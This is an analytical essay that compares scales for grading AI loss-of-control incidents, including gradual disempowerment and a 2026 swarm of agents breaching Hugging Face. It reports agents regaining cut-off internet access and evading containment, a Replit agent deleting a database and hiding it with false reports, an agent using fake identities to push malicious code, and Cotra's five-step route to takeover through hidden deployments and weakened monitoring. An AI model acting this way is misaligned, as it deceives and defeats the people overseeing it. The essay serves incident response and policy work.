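States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run courts and offices. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might become less responsive too. If AI systems also did the policing, officials could no longer refuse an order and protesters could no longer overwhelm the police. Elections might continue, but politicians would depend on AI systems to draft laws and even to explain what the law was.

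Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to keep another in check would only move the problem from one to the other. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, people would regain their spending power, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profit from automation would also have more money to influence that state.

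The result might be comfortable. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are richer than before but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes many small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. No single AI system causes a single defining event in that account, so a grader would struggle to say when control was lost.

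The basic mechanism is plausible because each step follows from ordinary competition, but how far it would go is less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI systems stayed unreliable at some essential jobs, the people who did those jobs would keep their bargaining power. Voters might also object to losing their income well before they lost their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect such resistance to weaken as economic power shifts, but they don't show that it would weaken fast enough.

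### How everyone can keep control except humanity

Chin and colleagues argue that control can be lost at a lower level without being lost at a higher one. The five-tier scale requires this to be possible. But gradual loss of control does not fit the scale's cumulative pattern, because humanity can lose control while each user, company and government can still stop its own AI systems.

In a simple game that illustrates how humanity could lose control, ten countries each decide whether to hand most of their economy and armed forces over to AI. A country that does so gains 3 points in wealth and security. But the people of each of the ten countries also lose 1 point, because the decision pressures every country to rely less on its people.

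| | This country hands over | This country holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None of the others hand over | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| All nine others hand over | 3 − 10 = −7 | −9 |

Each country scores 2 points more by handing over control, whatever the others do, so all ten hand it over and end up with −7 each. If all had held back, each would have scored 0. No AI system has disobeyed anyone, and any government can still switch off its own systems, but doing so alone would lower its score from −7 to −9. If the ten countries can't reach an agreement, the pattern is 00001.

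The government's mark may change later. A state that gets its revenue, policing and legal advice from AI systems might be unable to shut them down without collapsing, and the grade would then be 00011. Before that point, it could still shut them down, but doing so would cause terrible damage. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* treats the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" as critical in planning a response. For the gradual route, graders would need to decide how much damage is so great that a government has effectively lost the ability to stop its systems. They could record the estimated damage from stopping beside the grade, since it would probably rise for years before the mark changed.

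In the three levels that Chin and colleagues use, the failure in the game occurs between coordinated groups. Each country can set goals and achieve them, but the countries' goals don't fit together well enough to serve humanity's. Better control over individual AI systems would not help, because every government already controls its own.

### Who acts for humanity

No institution can give orders on behalf of humanity the way a board can for a company or a government can for a state. Under Chin and colleagues' definition, a group can have control only if it has some way of choosing goals. One of the failures they list is a group that can't come together to choose them, which is humanity's position on most subjects most of the time.

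Humanity has occasionally done better. In the 1980s, scientists measured the damage to the ozone layer, governments agreed in Montreal to phase out the chemicals responsible, and manufacturers switched to substitutes. Together, they sensed a problem, decided what to do and intervened, which are the three parts of Chin and colleagues' control loop. Humanity therefore seems able to control a particular problem without a world government when enough of the right parties cooperate.

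For AI, the weakest part of that loop is the decision. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes a July 2026 letter in which nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies asked the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. Some investors dismissed such talk as an attempt by the leading companies to shape regulation in their own favour. Whatever the motives, some signatories could order a pause at their own companies, and they were asking for a mechanism that would also cover their competitors.

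A workable test for the fifth tier is whether any parties could realistically agree on a correction and carry it out in time. If the United States and China could jointly stop a dangerous system, humanity would still have control even if nobody else had a say, though people elsewhere might reasonably complain that two governments were acting for them.

The word "realistically" leaves room for dispute. Ten countries may together have the power to reverse course but not trust each other enough to use it, and nobody can be sure until they try. Graders should enter a question mark for humanity when the power exists but an agreement looks doubtful. This would apply to much of the gradual route. In the sudden route, the power disappears, so humanity's mark is easier to assign but probably comes too late to be useful.

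### Whether humanity had control to lose

Some critics argue that humanity never had control and so can't lose it, a view Chin and colleagues attribute to Lee (2021). Humanity never voted on the industrial revolution or the internet, and nobody could have stopped them. If the critics are right, humanity should get a dash, like any other party that had no control to begin with, and the scale would stop at 4. A permanent loss of everyone's ability to change course would then get the same grade as a single government's failure.

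Kulveit and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that institutions had to take some account of people because they needed them. Even dictators needed soldiers who would obey. People would lose something real if that dependence ended, but it is closer to influence than to control, since nobody set a goal and steered towards it. Farm animals similarly get food and shelter because farmers need them healthy, but they don't control the farm.

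The ozone agreement is better evidence, because people set a common goal and largely achieved it. It shows that humanity can gain control of a technology after years without any. This suggests that the fifth tier should cover the loss of the possibility of such control, whether or not humanity was already exercising it.

Under this definition, the top tier doesn't require extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* notes that futures in which control is impossible to regain could range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. All of them would be locked in indefinitely. A prosperous world in which nobody could ever change course and a world in which almost everyone was dead would both score 5, so distinguishing them would require a measure of harm.

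### How close the 2026 incidents came

On the most defensible reading, the Hugging Face intrusion is a 3, two tiers below the top. Ajeya Cotra, one of its three outside investigators, thinks it came much closer to a takeover than that grade suggests. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a post giving her personal view, she writes that the intrusion feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with typical publicly known cases of AI agents cheating six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or found an answer file.

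That figure is a judgement of distance, not a probability. Cotra bases it on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their plans and their willingness to deceive. She thinks that after another jump of the same size, agents could be motivated to try very hard to keep a hidden rogue deployment running inside an AI company. She also thinks the most advanced agents will probably be capable of this within six months (by about the end of February 2027).

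From there, she describes a plausible route to a takeover. The agents:

1. establish a lasting deployment inside the company
2. draw newer and more capable models into it
3. weaken the company's security and monitoring
4. gain control of the company as it hands more work to them
5. take power from governments and armed forces that have come to depend on the company's systems

This route resembles *AI 2027* more than an escape, because the agents stay inside the company and people keep giving them computing power. The main disagreement is about how likely each step is once the previous one has happened. As an illustration, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%. Two people could therefore agree that the first step is close and still give chances of a takeover that differ by a factor of ten.

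Several facts suggest that the top tier is further away. Cotra acknowledges that the agents weren't trying to gain lasting power or hide from human investigators. Hugging Face shut them out, and METR's earlier tests suggested that a company could remove a rogue deployment once it made this a priority. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who distinguishes an AI system that misbehaves, as July's agents did, from a rogue one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

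The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is less sure that the agents stayed within OpenAI's reach. Platformer quotes his argument that the public evidence doesn't rule out a lasting rogue deployment inside OpenAI, or even agents copying their own weights out of the company, because the outside investigation didn't cover the agents' later attack on OpenAI's systems. Patel doubts that either happened, because the consequences would have been obvious by now. That reasoning is sensible for an agent that acts quickly, but one that was waiting might leave few traces.

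In *'Warning shots' for AI*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours says the known incidents did no significant damage, but it thinks a loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. These views are consistent, since limited damage can reflect the agents' aims as well as their abilities.

Older assessments are more reassuring but out of date. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. According to the report, agents reliably failed on longer tasks and could not yet operate autonomously for long. Five months later, OpenAI's agents kept a joint project going for days and regained internet access after the company had cut them off. This undermines part of the report's reasoning, although the agents never showed that they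 could survive a determined government effort to stop them.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to an active loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. Three of them rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered all of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the size of the risk. Strategic deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments. Only two studies covered autonomous replication, the most important property for an escape, and their findings conflicted.

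None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world, and all of them tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically, because a responsible experiment can't let an AI system act without containment. The July intrusion accidentally provided some of that realism, though it is only one case, because the targets were real and the agents weren't following a researcher's script.

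Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a different lesson from the intrusion. He worries that AI systems coordinate better than people and are much faster, Platformer reports. OpenAI's agents started working together within hours, while the two companies took a week after the attack to connect their investigations. The gap matters most at the top of the scale, where governments that don't trust one another would have to act together.

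Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, that this "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". In her post she explains that later agents may hide their tracks better and companies may cover up problems. Her six-month forecast will therefore be hard to check. She will have been right if someone discovers a lasting rogue deployment by the end of February, but if nobody does, the agents either weren't capable of one or hid it well.

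## Published scales that grade by other criteria

The five-tier scale does not measure how much damage an event does or how long it lasts. Other published schemes do, and they sometimes rank the same events in a different order. *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades events by severity and persistence. The Institute for Security and Technology's scheme raises a warning level as signs of trouble spread from laboratories to widely used products. An engineering study describes how controls weaken before they fail.

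### Severity and persistence

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote the Playbook at Apollo Research because existing definitions of loss of control were inconsistent. To find out what researchers mean by the term in practice, they looked at the events researchers describe.

They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for scenarios, meaning detailed accounts of how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. Forty scenarios fitted at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control, but only 12 of those were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the other eight include two pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war.

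Stix and colleagues placed each scenario on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall. Persistence doesn't include how hard it is to repair the damage already done.

Neither quantity has a natural unit, so they used economic cost as a stand-in for both. Larger disasters usually cost more, and so do disasters that take longer to stop. They converted the cost in dollars, C, into a score:

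score = 100 × log₁₀(C) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

Stix and colleagues give an event that costs $1 a score of 0 and one that costs $550 trillion, the top of their range, a score of 100. Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The result is three degrees of loss of control, whose boundaries they describe as inexact.

| Degree | What it covers | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | No minimum |
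| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty | About $1.4 billion, a score of 62 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction | Existential catastrophe, with no agreed figure |

In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow drastically before people manage to take the system offline. A deviation might be an unwanted purchase, as when OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option.

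The $1.4 billion threshold comes from a 2011 US government assessment of which disasters count as national events. The assessment set the minimum at $100 million in direct losses for floods, earthquakes and several other hazards, and at $1 billion for a cyberattack on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion figure for inflation.

The 12 scenarios are weak evidence that the boundary belongs here. The cheapest costs about $30 billion, so a threshold of $2 billion or $20 billion would have sorted them in the same way. Stix and colleagues don't count deviations as loss of control because they infer, from the absence of cheaper scenarios, that researchers don't use the term for small events. But people usually write such scenarios to warn of disasters, so the absence may only mean that few people write scenarios about small events such as lost files.

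A more serious weakness is that each scenario gets the same cost estimate on both axes. A scenario with a severity of 80 also has a persistence of 80, so every point lies on the diagonal and the graph contains no more information than a list of costs. Stix and colleagues accept that severity and persistence can differ but consider them roughly equivalent for these 12 scenarios.

They also say cost may not be the best measure and suggest health or wellbeing as alternatives. About half the estimates are their own rough calculations. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain for their method. They warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control ended, and that some deviations may be early signs of something worse.

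### Warning levels that rise as signs spread

The Institute for Security and Technology's scheme, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, adapts a method that US intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decided in advance which preparations would be worrying, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watched for them. In the scheme, an indicator is a worrying AI behaviour, and an indication is a documented case of it.

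The seven indicators are scheming, deception, manipulation of people, attempts at self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal other than the intended one) and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. The warning level depends mainly on where these behaviours appear and how many appear together.

| Level | Name | Main signs |
|---|---|---|
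| 0 | Baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Consistent patterns across real-world incidents, or at least two indicators together |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
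| 5 | Emergency | Control mechanisms and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

Ritika Verma, a co-author of the paper, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could in theory still reverse the situation. People can intervene and correct course at Level 3, but that ability may be breaking down at Level 4. The levels therefore take account of control but don't specify whose.

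Tkeshelashvili and colleagues compare their levels to the UK's terrorism threat levels, which describe the danger to a country at a given time rather than the seriousness of one attack. Their levels are therefore awkward for grading single incidents, since one incident can't be widespread.

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology nevertheless assigned Level 2 to the Hugging Face intrusion, the breakouts in Anthropic's tests, and an incident during testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It chose that level because the agents had reached real systems and all the cases included the same indicator, acquiring resources without permission.

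The wording of the levels could support higher grades. The Institute also found goal misgeneralisation in the Hugging Face case, and two indicators together are a sign of Level 3. In the most serious British case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The Institute found three indicators in that case, which is a sign of Level 4. It is unclear whether a case needs every sign on the Level 4 list or only one, so careful graders could differ by two levels.

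The Institute also made its assessment before the detailed accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion came out in late August. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) concluded from those accounts that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents wouldn't swarm and escape their test environments. Greater coordination is among the signs of Level 3, so the later evidence strengthens the case for raising the grade.

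A warning level can also be low because nobody has noticed the signs. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do. A company that improved its monitoring might therefore find more signs and raise the level even though its agents behaved no worse than before.

### Controls that weaken before they fail

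Barrett and colleagues began with a question about levels of loss of control, which they credit to Richard Mallah of the Centre for AI Risk Management and Alignment. They examine what causes control to fail rather than proposing numbered levels, and they describe how a control system can degrade for a long time before anything goes wrong.

That account follows the work of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer. When years pass without an accident, staff become complacent and don't update their understanding of the system as it changes. Weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several of them at once. Investigators often fix whatever set off the accident and leave the other weaknesses in place. Regular audits and a review of each change can reveal the weaknesses earlier.

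Barrett and colleagues examine how AI could make each part of a control system fail. The people in charge may be too slow, or may relax a safety rule because nothing has gone wrong since they introduced it. They may misjudge the AI system's goals or abilities. They may know that they should switch the system off but refuse because their business depends on it. The AI system may ignore commands that conflict with its goals, or manipulate the information that people use to check on it.

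To allow comparison with the other scales, this account can be simplified into three stages: adequate, degraded and failed. These stages are illustrative and do not appear in the study. They would distinguish a company that has neglected its monitoring from one that has maintained it, even if neither has had an incident, whereas the five-tier scale would give both a 0.

The stages would not show how serious a failure was. Barrett and colleagues also leave the management and regulatory layers above the immediate controller for later work, so their study can't be used to rank a developer's loss of control against a government's.

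### Three events on four scales

The table gives grades for Jason Lemkin's deleted database, the Hugging Face intrusion and gradual disempowerment. The grades for gradual disempowerment apply to the point where each user, company and government still controls its own AI systems but humanity can no longer change course. Entries marked with an asterisk come from the source that published the scale, and the rest are worked illustrations.

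| Scale | Deleted database | Hugging Face intrusion | Gradual disempowerment | Reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-tier scale | 1 | 3 | 5 | The grade is the highest party to have lost control |
| Playbook | Deviation* | Deviation | Out of scope* | Both incidents seem to have cost far less than $1.4 billion |
| Warning levels | 2 | 2* | 0 | The level depends on AI systems misbehaving |
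| Stages drawn from Barrett and colleagues | Failed | Failed | Degraded | The stage depends on whether controls have already failed |

Only the five-tier scale separates all three events. The Playbook puts the deletion and the intrusion in the same category because its threshold is so high. If the deletion cost $10,000 and the intrusion $50 million, their scores would be 27 and 52, both well below the threshold of 62. Even OpenAI's search for other incidents, at a little over $500,000 a day, would have to continue for more than seven years to reach the $1.4 billion that corresponds to that threshold.

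The two incidents should differ in persistence, because Replit could stop its agent and restore the data, whereas OpenAI's repairs kept its agents off the internet for only about two days. A single cost estimate for both axes can't show this difference.

Grading by damage also makes the grade depend partly on luck. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* described the damage disclosed at the time as limited. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research's chief executive, told the magazine that OpenAI was lucky the breach hit another AI company instead of ordinary people. The same agents with the same freedom could have done far more harm to a less prepared victim, but a scale based on control would give both events the same grade.

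The warning levels could even rank the deletion above the intrusion. The deletion is Level 2 as an isolated incident in real use. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in how Replit's agent covered it up, and three indicators in one case are a sign of Level 4. They argue that a seemingly minor incident can reveal a pattern that leads to worse failures. That is a good reason to investigate the agent's false reports, but it means the level partly reflects what might happen next, while the other scales grade what has already happened.

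The scales differ most on gradual disempowerment, which is at the top of the five-tier scale and the bottom of the warning levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss people gradually surrendering control to AI, but their seven indicators are all behaviours of AI systems. If every system followed its instructions, there might be nothing to report, and the warning level could stay at 0 for decades, then jump to 5 when people tried to change course and failed.

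Economic cost would be no better as a measure, because people could lose influence while becoming richer. Barrett and colleagues' account covers part of the problem, because it includes controllers who won't act because they depend on the AI system. But it fits individual companies and governments better than humanity as a whole, which has no single controller.

### Who can still act

The best argument for grading by who has lost control is that responders can learn from the grade who still has control, and therefore who can act and whom to alert, which they can't learn from grades like "Deviation" or "Level 2".

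Other researchers have linked an event's severity to who has to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates adversarial events, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, from accidental ones, which include gradual disempowerment. It sorts the responses to both into three severity classes. For accidental events, the responses are automatic kill switches and sandboxes in the lowest class, emergency shutdowns by regulators and the division of national networks in the middle class, and shutdowns across several countries in the highest. Responsibility therefore moves from companies to governments and then to governments acting together, much as it does on the upper tiers of the five-tier scale.

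Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. One calls for immediate escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm, when a developer loses control, a model's weights leave the developer's systems, or an AI system helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

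They would escalate before confirming harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. The Hugging Face intrusion met the last condition, because OpenAI had the agents' records and Hugging Face saw the damage. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a blog post on the same criteria, adds that a warning must arrive early enough for countries to contain an incident together.

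This is a reason to record who has lost control, but a weaker reason to reduce that record to a grade. A reader who sees a 5 may conclude that nobody is left to call, whereas the pattern for the gradual case, 00001, shows that every government can still act. The most useful party to alert may also be outside the tiers, such as a cloud provider or a victim that can defend itself, as Hugging Face did.

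### Whether persistence already covers this

Supporters of the Playbook could reply that persistence already reflects who has lost control, because each further party that loses control should make harm harder to interrupt and so more persistent. A good measure of persistence would also avoid arguments about whether a company is a user or a deployer, and it would account for a cloud provider's power to cut off an agent.

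Grading events by how hard they will be to stop is enough for some purposes. An official deciding how much emergency equipment to buy, for example, needs to know that but may not need to know who will stop them.

But events can be equally persistent for different reasons. Suppose an AI agent is running on rented servers. Only its developer can shut it down, and finding every copy will take a week. Suppose another agent's servers are in two countries whose governments could cut the power in an hour but need a week to agree. Both events last a week, so responders couldn't tell from a persistence score whether they need engineers or diplomats.

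Persistence also doesn't measure damage that remains after the harmful process has ended. When Google's Antigravity agent erased a user's drive, the deletion ended quickly but the photographs stayed lost. Gomez and colleagues treat irreversibility separately, in four steps. They ask whether people can contain the event, restore control, restore the technical systems and restore society to its earlier state. The user could contain the event and restore control without recovering the photographs.

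Who has lost control and how persistent an event is will often rise together, but neither can replace the other.

### One number or a profile

An alternative to choosing between the scales is to record a short profile of who lost control, for how long and with what harm.

| | Deleted database | Hugging Face intrusion | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lost control | The user (10000) | The developer (––1–0) | Humanity (00001) |
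| For how long | Until Lemkin returned to the project, at least | About 12 days | Possibly forever |
| With what harm | Loss of business records, which Replit restored | Access to 41 servers and four private code repositories, with no known injuries | Less influence for everyone, and possibly poverty |

The profile records that the intrusion lasted longer than a brief failure, which the Playbook's categories don't show, and that it caused no known injuries, which the five-tier grade leaves out. It also covers gradual disempowerment, even though that can happen without any AI system misbehaving.

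One precedent for recording harm in this way is the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which distinguishes ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and violations of human rights, and scores severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

Even harm can be hard to summarise in one score. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, including a flood of non-consensual deepfake images and psychological harm to chatbot users. These two scored 3 in several categories but never reached 4, the level for severe harm. Regulators had clearly treated both as severe, but the method had no way to combine scores across categories. A profile should therefore list the main harms instead of adding them up.

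Duration is the hardest entry to fill in for gradual disempowerment, because the loss has no clear starting date. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for continuing harms that affect many people and have no obvious beginning or end. They suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set limit. In the same way, a government could track the share of an AI system's advice that its officials accept without checking, and investigate if that share rose unusually fast.

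Some AI companies already collect data that could be used this way. According to Gomez and colleagues, Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than 1 in 1,000, but that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The study concerned individual users, not humanity as a whole, but a profile updated every year could record a similar rise that a single grade would miss.

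People can understand a single number faster than a page of entries, so a minister with ten minutes to make a decision would probably prefer the number. Officials can also agree in advance on what to do at each level. In the Institute's *Q&A*, Verma says the warning levels are meant to help policymakers recognise when to pause and intervene before a risk escalates.

A profile also can't always rank two events. One event is clearly worse than another if it is at least as bad on every entry and worse on at least one. By that test, the Hugging Face intrusion is worse than the deleted database. But suppose a hospital's AI agent ignores a nurse's command to stop and gives a patient a fatal dose a minute later. This loss of control is at a lower tier and much shorter than the intrusion, but the patient died, so the profile leaves the two events unranked.

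Ranking the intrusion and the hospital case with a single number requires deciding how much a death counts against 12 days in which a developer had no control of its agents. The five-tier scale ranks the intrusion higher because it gives harm no weight, while a scale based only on injuries would rank the hospital case higher. People can reasonably disagree about this, and it is better for a legislature to make the choice openly than to leave it to a grading formula.

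One compromise is to keep the profile and use it to decide which events must be reported. A law might require a report to the government if a developer loses control, if anyone loses control for more than a week, or if somebody is seriously hurt. The intrusion and the hospital death would then both require a report, even though the profile can't rank them. If legislators later changed the rule, officials could apply the new version to old profiles. They couldn't do that with a list of grades, because a grade of 3 doesn't show how long an event lasted or whether anyone was hurt.

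The drawback of a profile is that it needs more evidence than a grade, and often only the developer has that evidence. If OpenAI had published only the date it shut its agents down, the profile would have a question mark for the intrusion's duration.
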